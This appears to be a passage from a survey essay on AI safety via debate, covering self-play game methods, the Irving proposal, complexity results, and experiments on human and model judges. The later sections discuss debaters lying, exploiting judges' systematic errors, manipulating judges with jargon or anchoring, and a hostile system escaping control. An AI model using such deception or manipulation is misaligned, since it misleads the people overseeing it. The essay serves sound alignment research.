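
Pluribus played six-player poker, where neither the guarantee for equilibrium play nor the theorem about averages holds. Its success is evidence that the methods can work without the guarantee, at least in poker.

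### ReBeL and the return of AlphaZero's loop

Brown and colleagues' program ReBeL restores the property that AlphaZero needs by changing what counts as a position. Brown and colleagues imagine a card game in which a referee holds the players' cards. On each turn a player announces a complete plan, such as "with an ace I would raise 80% of the time", and the referee carries it out using the real card. Everyone can then work out how likely each player is to hold each card, and these probabilities become part of the position. No player knows anything the others don't, and the game is strategically the same as the original.

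In ReBeL, a position consists of the public cards and bets, plus a probability for every hand each player might hold. In a two-player zero-sum game, every such position has a single value. A network can learn these values through self-play, as in AlphaZero, with CFR as the search algorithm. DeepStack's network had learned from randomly generated situations, which Brown and colleagues compare to learning Go by placing stones at random.

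One difficulty arises only in real matches, where the opponent's strategy is unknown. Suppose ReBeL plays second in the modified rock-paper-scissors and calculates the first player's strategy as 40.01% rock, 39.99% paper and 20% scissors. The best reply to that strategy is to play paper every time, but an opponent who predicted this would win with scissors. ReBeL instead stops its calculation after a random number of rounds and assumes that the opponent is using the strategy from that round. It may play paper with certainty in any one game, but its choices average out to an equilibrium over many games.

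This method takes more computation as the number of possible hands grows. Texas hold'em has only 1,326, while Stratego, a board game in which each player secretly arranges 40 pieces, has more than 10^33 possible arrangements.

### Simpler methods since 2025

Recent work has made the gap between poker's self-play and ordinary self-play look smaller. Ordinary self-play here means training by policy gradient, which makes choices more likely if they led to wins, as in the training of AlphaGo's self-play network. Researchers had long considered this method unsound for games with hidden information because the strategies it learns can cycle.

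Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, suspected that earlier studies had simply tuned it badly. They compared seven algorithms in 7,000 training runs on five games. One was liar's dice, and the others were versions of tic-tac-toe and Hex in which players cannot see each other's moves. These games are small enough to compute exploitability exactly. Algorithms based on CFR, or on repeatedly training best responses to earlier strategies, failed to outperform three policy-gradient methods. One of the three, magnetic mirror descent, chooses each new strategy π to maximise

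expected value of π − α × KL(π, ρ) − (1/η) × KL(π, current strategy)

KL measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. The strategy ρ is a fixed reference, such as choosing every action equally often. The second term therefore penalises predictable play, and the third penalises sudden changes. Standard policy-gradient methods contain similar terms, but researchers usually give much less weight to the one that encourages randomness.

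Rudolph and colleagues do not consider the question settled, because four of their five games resemble one another, they tested only one version of each rival approach, and the rivals might have done better with longer training. Theoretical support is starting to appear, though. Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2024) prove in *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence* that, with one such method, at least some of the strategies produced during training come close to equilibrium without averaging. The equilibrium is that of a slightly altered game, in which players are also rewarded for staying near a reference strategy.

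*Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes DeepNash, a program that reached the level of human experts through self-play without any search. Ataraxos, a program by Sokota and colleagues, then beat Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player in history, with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss. Its training cost a few thousand dollars. Training began with large updates and a strong penalty for predictable play, and both were reduced over time. A second network learned to predict the opponent's hidden pieces, so the program could search through likely arrangements during a match. Niemeijer had three weeks to look for weaknesses in the program and knew it would not adapt to him.

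An even simpler method worked for Generals.io, an online war game in which players see only their own territory and its surroundings. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained a network only against its current self, rewarding it only for the game's outcome, plus a bonus for randomness. After seven days on four graphics processors, it beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. A running average of the network's parameters consistently played better than the latest network. Averaging parameters smooths out sudden changes, as averaging strategies does in the theorem, but the two methods are different.

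Wins against people are weaker evidence than exact calculations of exploitability, but these results still matter for debate. The original form of CFR stores a total for every action at every information set, which is infeasible when the actions are sentences. Policy gradients don't require this, and developers already use them to train language models.

### Which kind of game debate is

Unlike poker players, debaters who take turns have no private information. Neither can be sure how the judge will decide, but they are equally uncertain, so the judge's decision adds only chance to the game, like a future roll of the dice.

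Debate resembles poker because the debaters have limited computing power, which is partly why Irving and colleagues refer to Nash equilibria instead of optimal play. Suppose Alice reports the result of a long calculation that Bob has no time to repeat. Bob can't tell whether the result is true or invented, so he is in much the same position as the poker player who holds the 2 and faces a bet.

Bob gains nothing by challenging Alice's results if she never invents any, but if he never challenges them, she can invent them safely. The equilibrium might therefore include some lies and some unfounded challenges, at rates that depend on how the judge treats a challenge. This would conflict with the hope of Irving and colleagues that both debaters try to tell the truth in every equilibrium. The comparison with poker is limited, however, because a debater with more computing power could check more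 of the other's claims, whereas no amount of thought reveals an opponent's card.

Debate rules can also introduce hidden information by having both debaters make their statements simultaneously. Irving and colleagues suggest this format if speaking first or last turns out to be an advantage, but warn that it may be noisier or harder to learn.

Irving and colleagues' proposal to let each debater read the other's earlier activations would reduce the hidden information in debate, like playing poker with the cards face up. Bob could in principle see whether Alice knows that her result is false or is only guessing. Irving and colleagues expect that intentional lies would become trivial to discover, though not necessarily to refute, because Bob must still convince a judge who cannot read the activations. They add that training must treat the activations as fixed inputs, because otherwise Alice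 could learn to shape her own activations to disrupt Bob's play.

Without such access, debaters face hidden information, and the most exact methods from poker will not work. ReBeL needs a list of everything the opponent might be holding, and no one can list everything a language model might privately have worked out. The remaining option is policy gradient methods with enough randomness and small enough steps. The evidence for these methods in large games is mostly wins against people and other programs.

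Noam Brown, who worked on Libratus, Pluribus and ReBeL, and his co-authors limit the guarantees in the ReBeL paper to two-player zero-sum games. For games with more players, they say only that related techniques have sometimes worked in practice. The standard form of debate is a two-player zero-sum game. Irving and colleagues also describe a version with a new pair of debaters at each step, so that no debater has to defend an earlier one's mistake. The judge would score each pair separately. They note that the theory of games with many players is more complicated, and that the most impressive results of self-play have come from zero-sum games.

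## The case that debaters can be trained as Go programs were

AlphaGo helped inspire the debate proposal, as Irving explained in a podcast interview, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019). He had been thinking about amplification, Christiano's method, in which a person splits a hard question into easier ones, an AI system answers those (splitting them further where necessary), and the person combines the answers. Irving worried that so much splitting would be inefficient and that developers would therefore prefer less safe methods. AlphaGo reassured him because it searched explicitly through a tree of possible moves and was very strong. He added that the search had also been important for training, which is truer of AlphaGo Zero than of the first AlphaGo.

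He had also been stuck on a problem about explanations. If people can't check an AI system's answers, its developers could train a second module to explain them. But the explanations might be hard to understand too, so the developers would need a third module to explain those, and so on. Irving thought this was adding "ridiculous epicycles". After AlphaGo, he realised that the modules could look for flaws instead. If one module finds flaws in the answer and the next finds flaws in that criticism, they are opponents in a zero-sum game, and machine learning seemed to be very good at those.

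Irving cited AlphaGo and OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2 as successes, but said that the algorithms for poker and for games with many players were more complicated and worked less well. Two-player zero-sum games are also easier in theory. If such a game is small enough to write out as a table, a computer can find an equilibrium efficiently. For games with more players, or games that are not zero-sum, there is probably no efficient method that always works. Simple methods later succeeded in games with hidden information, such as Stratego, which supports Irving's case because debaters usually can't see each other's reasoning.

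### Go as a debate

Suppose a novice wants to know the best move in a game of Go. AlphaZero suggests one, but the novice is far too weak to judge it. A second copy of AlphaZero then shows the best countermove, the first copy answers that, and so on until the game ends, when the novice only has to count the score. Irving and colleagues therefore view AlphaZero as a debate judged by the rules of Go, and they take it as a reason to expect superhuman performance from debate.

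The same procedure settles which side is winning. If one debater says that Black wins from some position and the other says White, they can play the game out. The novice only has to check that each move is legal and look at the final board, without understanding the strategy or even remembering the whole game. Irving and colleagues suggest that a person might similarly judge a debate of 100 statements while understanding only three at a time, although they suspect that people would make more mistakes this way.

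Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, also treat a Go match as a debate, in which each move is an argument for the claim "my strategy is the better one". They compare it to a debate about the solution to a system of equations. In both cases it is easy to tell who won, so the most convincing answer is always the most accurate. This is not true of their other two examples, choosing a restaurant and choosing between immigration policies.

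They call two-player zero-sum games a prime example of a problem for which the best existing method can be seen as debate. Few problems start out as games of this kind, but researchers have turned some others into games, including combinatorial problems and theorem proving.

Kovařík and Carey also show how a debate about an ordinary question can have the same structure as Go. In their model, both debaters know the relevant facts and the judge follows a fixed rule. Once the debaters have chosen their answers, the exchange of arguments is a zero-sum game of perfect information, so it has a value. Choosing an answer is a simpler game, like rock-paper-scissors, in which the payoff for each pair of answers is the value of the debate that would follow. Game theorists understand both kinds of game well. A real debater could only estimate these values, just as AlphaZero could only estimate the value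 of a Go position.

Training debaters to win may lead to better answers, despite the worry that they will care about winning instead of finding the best answer. Irving replied to a similar worry in the Future of Life Institute interview by pointing out that Go players also try to beat each other, yet over many games they have jointly discovered better moves. Debate will have the same effect only if better answers win more often.

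### Why one debate can be enough

A single game of Go covers almost none of the ways it could have gone. If the players are strong, the result is still evidence about the moves they didn't make, and the case for debate relies on the same inference.

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* illustrates it with a longer version of the vacation example. Instead of raising the passport problem, Alice could have said that Bali is too hot. Bob would have replied that the traveller prefers too hot to too cold. Alice could then have said that Alaska is pleasantly warm in the summer, but she would have lost again when Bob pointed out that it is January.

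The judge sees only the debate about the passport, which Alice lost. But if Alice is good at predicting which arguments will succeed, her defeat is evidence that she would have lost every other debate about Alaska and Bali. The same reasoning applies to the value of a position in Go, because if a player's best move loses, all the others lose too. If the debaters could choose from 100 statements at each of four turns, there would be 100 million possible debates, and the judge would need to read only one.

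This inference also explains some unusual rules. A debater who abandons one argument for another, for example by switching from Alaska to Hawaii, should lose, because the first was supposed to be the best available. A debater also needs to refute only one of the opponent's points, whereas in competitive debating between people, leaving any point unanswered is a fault. Irving and colleagues expect that some judges will find this unintuitive and need explicit instructions.

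Even a very short debate can settle a question with many possible answers. Suppose there are 1,000 possible destinations and the judge can correctly compare any two. Alice names one, and Bob wins if he can name a better one. Alice can be sure of winning only if she names the best of the 1,000, so the judge can find it by comparing a single pair. Amplification would need about ten levels of questions if each level halved the remaining destinations.

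Irving applied the same idea to large pieces of work. Two debaters could each write a 300-page book and then argue about which is better. If one book contains a subtle, malicious argument, the other debater can point to the passage and win. The best opening move is therefore to write the best possible book, and the judge doesn't have to read either book in full.

All this depends on the debaters being strong. Irving gave the example of a debate about whether black swans exist in a world that has exactly one. Alice says there are none and challenges Bob to produce one. If Bob can't find the swan, the false claim wins. This can happen even if the debaters are equally strong, since neither may know where the swan is. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* expresses the hope that weaker debaters, if well matched, will at least not give malicious answers. They would miss important arguments, but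 misleading the judge would still be a losing strategy.

### Debate and PSPACE

Irving and colleagues make the argument more precise with an analogy from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory a computer needs to solve them. In the analogy, the debaters are given a question q with a yes-or-no answer, and Alice argues for yes. An algorithm H replaces the human judge. It takes q and the debaters' statements as input and outputs 1 if Alice wins. H must run in polynomial time, so its running time can grow no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. The debaters have unlimited computing power.

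The table shows which problems such a judge can decide if the debaters play optimally. The symbol ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every".

| Statements | The answer is yes if | Class of problems |
|---|---|---|
| None | H(q) = 1 | P |
| One, by Alice | ∃x: H(q, x) = 1 | NP |
| Two, by Alice and then Bob | ∃x ∀y: H(q, x, y) = 1 | Σ₂P |
| Polynomially many, alternating | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ …: H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1 | PSPACE |

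P contains the problems that the judge could solve alone. NP contains those for which the judge can check a solution someone else has found. PSPACE contains every problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it needs exponential time. Complexity theorists believe PSPACE is far larger than NP.

The proof uses a standard theorem that every problem in PSPACE can be written as a formula like the one in the last row, with a suitable judge H. This formula describes a debate. It is true exactly when Alice has an opening statement such that, for every reply by Bob, she has a further statement, and so on, until H declares her the winner. That is, it is true exactly when Alice has a winning strategy, so if both debaters play optimally, she wins exactly when the correct answer is yes. ∃ and ∀ correspond to the maximum and minimum in the definition of optimal play.

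Counting prime numbers shows how a weak judge can settle a hard question. There are six primes up to 16, but suppose Alice says there are seven.

1. The judge asks how many are in each half of the range. Alice says four from 1 to 8 and three from 9 to 16.
2. The first number is correct, so Bob challenges the second. Alice now has to divide her three primes, and says that one is between 9 and 12 and two are between 13 and 16.
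3. Bob challenges the range from 13 to 16. Alice says that there is one prime in 13–14 and one in 15–16.
4. Bob challenges 15–16. Alice says that 15 is prime.
5. The judge checks 15, finds that it is 3 × 5, and declares Bob the winner.

At each step the judge only checks that Alice's two numbers add up to her previous claim. If her total is false, at least one of the two must be false, so Bob always has something to challenge. If Alice had said six and kept telling the truth, Bob would have had no false number to challenge. For the primes up to 2^100, the debate would take 100 rounds of halving, and the judge would still test only one number.

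The same method can check a long simulation. If the debaters disagree about its state after a trillion steps, they can narrow the dispute to a single step by halving the range about 40 times. Irving and colleagues note that this fails if the simulation involves chance, because Alice could choose random events that are each plausible but together lead to an extremely unlikely result. Perfect play in Go is also in PSPACE if the number of moves is limited, and the natural way to debate it is to play the game.

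Irving and colleagues use the result to argue that a limited judge need not limit what debate can achieve, though they do not expect machine learning to solve every problem in PSPACE. In their view, the main limits would be the debaters' abilities and the developers' ability to train them. But the theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, and an honest Alice needs a lot of it if she has to count all the primes up to 2^100.

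*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) limits the honest debater's computing time as well as the judge's. For problems that have a debate of this kind, the side with the correct answer has a strategy that fits within the time limit and gives it the larger expected payoff. The paper presents this as a justification for self-play training, and it is a better one than the PSPACE result because a real AI system could run the honest strategy. But proving that a winning strategy exists does not prove that training will find it, and AlphaZero still lost games of Go even though Go has an optimal strategy.

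### What debate would inherit from games

Irving and colleagues propose training a model to predict human verdicts and letting it judge most of the debates, since they can't be scored automatically. People could check the model by judging some of the same debates. The model should need less data than the debaters if judging is easier than debating. In the 2019 interview, Irving called this an unresolved concern, because if judging required human-level ability, developers would have to align the judge before they could use it to align the debaters.

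With such a judge, the debaters could in principle use any algorithm for zero-sum games, including Monte Carlo tree search. Debate would also benefit from future research on self-play and other competitive training methods. Irving thought debate in natural language might need search like AlphaGo Zero's, but he first wanted to find out whether ordinary methods for training language models would be enough. A trained debater could also use search when it answers questions, simulating 1,000 debates before it settles on an answer, much as a Go program explores many continuations before it moves.

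Self-play also provides a natural curriculum. At first, both debaters act at random, so Alice only needs to be slightly better than random to win. As she improves, Bob has to improve too, so each always has an opponent of about the right difficulty. Developers now start with language models that can already argue, so debaters no longer need the easiest stage, but the difficulty can still rise as they improve.

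The debaters must also be about equally strong, because a much stronger Alice could tell lies that Bob couldn't refute. Self-play achieves this easily by using the same network for both sides. Human debaters are rarely so evenly matched, since one lawyer may be better than the other. But a network can still be better at one role than the other, or better at defending some answers than others.

Irving and colleagues suggest correcting for any advantage from speaking order with something like komi, the extra points that White gets in Go. Suppose judges scored debaters out of 100, and the second speaker averaged four points more than the first when the debaters were equally good. The second speaker would then have to lead by more than four points to win. Irving and colleagues don't know how best to ask people for such scores. They think the correction could still work if the judge only names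 a winner, as long as the verdicts are noisy enough, because a debater's chance of winning would then vary smoothly with how well it argued.

### An experiment with handwritten digits

The 2018 paper includes one experiment with AI debaters, which used MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. The debaters had access to the whole image, while the judge, a small neural network, received only a few pixels.

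Irving and colleagues first trained the judge to recognise digits from either four or six pixels chosen at random from the digit itself. The judge was right 48.2% of the time with four pixels and 59.4% with six. They did not train the judge any further during the debates. One debater argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns revealing one pixel each. The debaters could choose which pixels to reveal, but they could not lie about them.

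In the main version, the liar had to name a digit at the start and stick to it. After the last pixel, the judge compared only the two debaters' digits, and the debater whose digit it rated more likely won. In a second version, the liar did not name a digit and won if the judge chose any wrong one.

The debaters chose their pixels with the PUCT search rule from AlphaGo Zero. They had no trained network to suggest promising moves, so the search gave every available pixel the same prior probability. Each move used 10,000 simulations, each run to the end of the debate, where the judge evaluated the result. In the main version, the researchers tested all nine possible lies for each image and counted the image as a win for the liar if any lie succeeded. They averaged three games for each lie because the liar would otherwise have benefited from having nine chances to get lucky.

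| Pixels | Judge alone | Who moved first | Honest wins, liar not committed | Honest wins, liar committed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | Honest | 51.0% | 83.8% |
| 4 | 48.2% | Liar | 68.4% | 86.7% |
| 4 | 48.2% | Average | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | Honest | 67.4% | 87.4% |
| 6 | 59.4% | Liar | 81.5% | 90.4% |
| 6 | 59.4% | Average | 74.4% | 88.9% |

When the debaters had to commit to a digit, debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. Part of this increase came from an easier task, because the judge chose among ten digits when alone but between only two in the debate. The version without commitment, where the judge still chose among all ten, is a fairer comparison. In that version, accuracy rose by 15 percentage points with six pixels and by 11.5 with four. These smaller gains are still impressive, since an opponent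 whose goal was to make the judge fail chose half of the pixels.

In OpenAI's announcement of the paper, Irving and colleagues suggest that the honest debater usually won because an image probably contains more pixels that convincingly support the truth than pixels that convincingly support a lie. With six pixels, the liar won on the remaining 11.1% of images, most often by arguing for an 8 or a 9. The rules may have made these lies easier by barring the debaters from revealing black pixels. The best way to show that a digit is not an 8 would be to reveal a black pixel where an 8 has a white one.

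The experiment doesn't test whether self-play produces good debaters, because the researchers didn't train any. For each image and order of play, the search used about 1.6 million verdicts from the judge (six moves of 10,000 simulations in each of 27 games), more than any human could provide. Irving and colleagues describe the setup as a model of debaters that have learned to predict the judge perfectly, so the results are evidence about near-optimal play with this particular judge.

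The experiment also assigned each debater a side, whereas in the proposed game both can choose the truth. Irving and colleagues argue that if the honest side beats every liar, honesty is the best strategy, and a debater trained to play optimally would choose it. By the same reasoning, a debater that could choose its side would have had a reason to lie about the images on which a lie won. According to *Research update RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy*, no published experiment with language models had yet trained debaters that could choose their positions.

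Kovařík and Carey studied an idealised version of the pixel game, in which each debater reveals N facts and the judge updates on them by the laws of probability. If the answer depends on at most N facts, optimal debate finds the truth, because either debater can reveal all of them alone. With N + 1 relevant facts, the result can be completely wrong. Suppose the question is whether N + 1 dials are all turned to their maximum, and they are. Before the debate, the judge thinks it almost impossible for any one dial to be at its maximum. An honest debater can reveal only N of the dials, so the judge will still be confident that the last one is lower, and the liar can win by revealing unrelated facts.

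Unlike Alice in the debate about primes, these debaters can't make a general claim and defend it one piece at a time. Kovařík and Carey think such claims are critical to the success of debate. OpenAI's researchers tried a game that allowed such claims, with people as both debaters and judge. Two debaters saw a photograph of a cat or a dog and could say anything to a judge who could not see it, but each could reveal only one pixel. An honest debater might say that one spot was the cat's green eye, and a liar might answer that it was a blade of grass. The honest debater could then point out that grass would also be green just above or below that spot, forcing the liar towards a claim that one pixel would disprove. The honest side usually won, but the games were informal and no win rates were published.

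The idealised game also always favours whoever speaks last, and Kovařík and Carey treat this advantage as a warning that the debaters' answers may be inaccurate. Suppose the true answer is a number between 0 and 1, and optimal arguments lead the judge to 0.4 if one debater speaks last and to 0.8 if the other does. Every answer between 0.4 and 0.8 is then equally good for winning, so an optimal debater may give an answer that is wrong by 0.2 or more. Komi would make the debate fair to the debaters, but their answers could be just as wrong.

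### What the case assumes

If lying is indeed harder than refuting a lie, Irving and colleagues hope that three other claims are also true:

- In every Nash equilibrium, both debaters try to tell the truth as convincingly as possible.
- Some form of gradient descent, the usual method for training neural networks, can find approximate equilibria, for example through self-play like AlphaZero's, and training is stable near them.
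- At equilibrium, the debaters are about as capable as AI systems trained without any safety measures.

The success of Go and chess programs mainly supports the second claim. It is little evidence about whether lies are hard to tell, because the rules of Go determine the winner and a player can't affect the result by making false statements. The third claim matters because developers might abandon debate if it produced weaker systems. AlphaZero provides some support for this claim, because it became stronger than its rivals even though it learned only from games against itself. Debate also doesn't restrict the design of the network, but training debaters takes more computation than training a system to answer directly.

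No real system will reach optimal play, so the proposal also depends on how debaters behave when they fall slightly short of it. Irving and colleagues hope that such debaters would sometimes miss arguments but would not deliberately mislead the judge. They admit this is "far from a solid argument", and they treat it as separate from the question of whether training can get close to equilibrium.

In Filan's *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving* (2022), Irving still wanted safety to depend on strong play, but he had come to think that the original format, in which the judge stays silent until the end, was a mistake. In an informal debate about quantum computing, in which he argued for the true answer, the judge misunderstood the question and nobody corrected the error. A debater who wants to win should therefore ask what the judge thinks while there is still time to respond. Go players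 don't need to do this because they know exactly how the rules will score the game.

Filan asked whether this would also help a debater manipulate the judge. Irving accepted that it might, but thought the benefits clearly outweighed the risk. He would not feel safe with a strong, malicious debater whose only weakness was a poor understanding of people. He wanted the safety of debate to come from the debaters playing well and the equilibrium being honest.

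More recently, Buhl and colleagues, who include Irving, have listed two requirements besides good human judgements: a solution to obfuscated arguments, and exploration guarantees. An obfuscated argument contains a mistake that the honest debater cannot locate, even if it knows the conclusion is false. Exploration guarantees would assure us that training tries enough strategies to find the good ones.

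## The case that a judge is not a rulebook

Self-play makes a program better at whatever decides who wins. The score decides a game of Go, so the program gets better at Go, but a judge's opinion decides a debate, so debaters get better at persuading the judge, whether or not they are right. If the judge reliably makes a certain mistake, optimal debaters will exploit it. Better self-play could therefore lead to worse verdicts, because weak debaters might never discover the mistake.

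Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, make this objection and support it with an experiment on human judges. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, cite a theoretical argument by Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata that judges' systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win. Researchers call this judge hacking, and Kenton and colleagues have observed it in training.

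Irving shares the underlying worry and illustrated it with Go in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours. A Go program that trains against an opponent of fixed strength learns moves that work only against that opponent, and then loses badly to a strong one. Irving, a fairly good amateur, found that his play got worse when he gave weak players large handicaps too often. Self-play avoids this problem in Go because the opponent improves along with the player. In debate the opponent improves too, but the judge may not. Debaters can therefore pick up habits that work only on that judge, unless their opponents can persuade the judge not to reward those habits.

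The table compares the rules of Go with a judge. Its figure for the cost of a human verdict comes from Liu and colleagues, who paid each person to read and judge one debate.

| | Rules of Go | Judge of a debate |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A scoring procedure that a computer can run | A person, or a model standing in for one |
| Cost of a verdict | Almost nothing | About 15 minutes and $4.50 for a person, much less for a model |
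| Errors | None, because the score defines the winner | Both random and systematic |
| Players' influence on the decision | Only through their moves | Through style and selective use of facts, as well as sound arguments |
| Checking afterwards | Anyone can recount the board | Possible only if someone can find the right answer another way |

### The price of a verdict

The smaller version of AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in three days of training. If a person took ten minutes to judge a debate, judging that many debates would take about 817,000 hours, or roughly 400 working years. Finishing in three days would require more than 11,000 people judging around the clock.

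Money is less of an obstacle. At $4.50 each, 4.9 million verdicts would cost about $22 million, which a large AI company could afford. But Liu and colleagues' debates were six speeches about a detective story that anyone could follow. Debates about medicine or cryptography would take longer to judge and might require better-paid judges. On the other hand, debaters that start out as language models may need far fewer debates than AlphaGo Zero needed games.

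Even so, a model will probably have to give most verdicts, as Irving and colleagues proposed. They also worried that debate might lose out to training in simulated environments, which need no human input and can be much faster, even if less safe.

A model judge is cheaper than human judges but adds another source of error, because it may mispredict their verdicts, which may themselves be wrong. Debaters can exploit both kinds of mistake. A model trained on human verdicts from early debates may also be unreliable on the unusual arguments that debaters discover later, so developers would have to keep collecting human verdicts throughout training.

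### Random and systematic errors

Some errors do little harm. Suppose a judge gives the wrong verdict at random 10% of the time. A debater that would win a fraction w of its debates before a perfect judge now wins

0.9w + 0.1(1 − w) = 0.1 + 0.8w

This still increases with w, so the best strategy before the perfect judge is also the best before this one, and the equilibria are the same. But the advantage of a better strategy is only 80% as large, so in close contests training would need about 1/0.8² ≈ 1.6 times as many debates to detect the same improvement. A judge who errs at random with probability e multiplies every difference by 1 − 2e, which is zero only if the judge is no better than a coin toss.

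Suppose that a different judge is right 99% of the time but always believes a debater who invents a precise statistic. Untrained debaters rarely do this, so the judge looks better than the one who errs at random. But a debater who invents statistics will beat one who doesn't, so training rewards inventing them. At optimal play, both debaters may invent statistics in every debate, and the judge's accuracy before training doesn't predict its accuracy in those debates.

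The 2018 experiment with handwritten digits is a small example of this. The judge's mistakes on random pixels were fairly scattered across the digits, but the successful lies were concentrated on two of them. A 5 was particularly easy to pass off as an 8, and a 4 as a 9. The liar found these weak points by searching, without any training.

Language models that act as judges also make lopsided errors. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that in 14 of 20 conditions, at least 70% of the judge's errors came from accepting wrong answers rather than rejecting right ones. For one weak pair of models, the errors were split about evenly between the two kinds. A judge that tends to accept answers gives debaters a reason to defend wrong ones confidently.

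Irving and colleagues reply that a judge doesn't have to be perfect. Their theorem about PSPACE suggests that beyond some threshold of judging ability, what debate can achieve depends almost entirely on the debaters. They use a dispute about a proof thousands of pages long to show how little the judge might need to know. Alice says that the first mistake is in a certain lemma, and the debaters narrow their disagreement to a single inference. Both accept that the free functor is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, and that forgetful functors and left adjoints are unique. A judge who doesn't know what a functor is can still conclude that the free functor is unique and that Alice is wrong. Alice can't then move on to another lemma, because she said that this one contained the first mistake.

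Irving and colleagues expect readers to find this example unsettling. They don't know whether people are good at checking statements full of words they don't understand, or whether a debater could slip in a hidden flaw. They say it will take experiments to find out whether people are above the threshold.

A longer debate can also partly make up for a weaker judge. Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge and found that extra turns helped more than they had with the standard judge. When Alice had an extra turn to answer Bob's criticism, training with the weakened judge produced almost as many correct solutions as training with the standard judge did without that turn.

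### Manipulation in front of an opponent

Debate has a defence against manipulation that simpler kinds of human feedback lack. If Alice tries to manipulate the judge, Bob can win by pointing it out. Irving and colleagues would also keep statements short, because they doubt that a single short sentence could make someone do something dangerous. Alice would need several, and Bob could reply in between. They add that developers might notice early attempts at manipulation, for example if one debater suddenly began to win whenever it spoke first.

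This defence requires Bob to recognise the manipulation and explain it before it works. Short statements also disadvantage answers that need a long explanation. Irving and colleagues acknowledge that watching for suspicious wins would not help if the first successful manipulation let a hostile system escape its developers' control.

Liu and colleagues tested how far rhetoric can move human judges. They took four detective stories with known solutions and had language models debate who was guilty, with one side accusing the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. The debaters could interpret the evidence differently but could not invent facts. For each story, the researchers made one plain debate and 16 versions in which one side used a manipulative technique:

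- anchoring, which relies on people giving too much weight to what they hear early
- logical fallacies, such as false dilemmas
- professional-sounding jargon
- extra length

Each technique was applied equally often to the true and the false accusation. Each of 369 people judged one debate and could earn an extra 50 cents for identifying the culprit. On average, the techniques moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for individual techniques ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant.

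The effect is worrying because the evidence in the story stayed the same. But the experiment didn't really test Bob's ability to expose manipulation. The researchers rewrote one side's speeches but left the other side's unchanged, so the opponent was still answering the original version. They also kept a manipulated debate only if it changed the verdict of at least one of six model judges in the intended direction and didn't push any the other way. This selection makes the average effect larger than it would be for a random attempt at manipulation, although training would also select for whatever worked.

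The judges who noticed the manipulation provide indirect evidence that exposing it might help. Of the 88 judges who correctly said which side was biased, 48% had sided with it, compared with 63% of the others. But the judges answered the question about bias only after giving their verdict, and those who had rejected a side may have been more willing to call it biased.

The verdicts were also more accurate when the side accusing the culprit spoke first (63%) than when it spoke second (41%). Liu and colleagues attribute this to speaking order. However, that side spoke first in every version of two stories and second in every version of the other two, so the difference could also be due to the stories.

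Judges who explained their decision in terms of physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who focused on other things, such as motive. Liu and colleagues suggest giving judges a checklist of what to assess before they decide, as some researchers have recommended for courts. They haven't yet tested whether this would help.

We also don't know what would happen if both debaters used such techniques, as they probably would after self-play. An honest debater can use jargon too, so the effects might partly cancel out. Liu and colleagues told their models to use the techniques and did not study whether models would learn them through training.

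A debater has another incentive to mislead when the judge only names a winner. Irving and colleagues compare a losing debater to a Go player who is behind and starts a large, risky fight. Because only winning counts, the player accepts a worse expected score for a better chance of winning. A losing debater might likewise gamble on a lie instead of searching for a subtle but sound argument. The judge could discourage such gambles by giving one debater a score between −1 and 1 and the other the negative of that score. A lie that usually weakened a debater's position would then lower its average reward. But if the judge struggles to name the winner, giving a meaningful score may be even harder.

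### Judges with beliefs of their own

Unlike jargon, a judge's existing beliefs can favour a particular answer. Psychologists call this belief bias when people evaluate an argument by how believable its conclusion seems instead of whether it is valid. If Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge already believes, Bob may be unable to change the judge's mind, because his best reply may rely on facts that both debaters accept but the judge doesn't. Irving and colleagues expect optimal debaters to try to influence this bias, which would help if the bias is easier to reduce than to amplify, and would do harm otherwise.

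They suggest several remedies, including taking a majority vote among randomly chosen judges, giving more weight to people who judge well, and training judges. Carro and colleagues tested some of these ideas on people and AI models. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological topics that most people know little about. Each pair was linked to a broader belief. For example, someone who thinks supersonic passenger aircraft never existed is likely to accept the false statement that American policy in the 1970s concerned only exploratory research.

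Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended an assigned statement in three turns of up to 100 words, writing simultaneously. The judges chose a statement before reading the debate and again afterwards. About half started with the correct broader belief and half with the false one. For comparison, some judges instead questioned a single AI consultant that argued for one of the statements, true or false. The study included 507 people across five human experiments.

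| Human judges | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Single consultant | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, individual verdicts | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a question on a related point | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Debate, majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The improvements were statistically significant for individual verdicts on the debated question and for both kinds of voting. Discussion among the judges after the debate added no measurable improvement.

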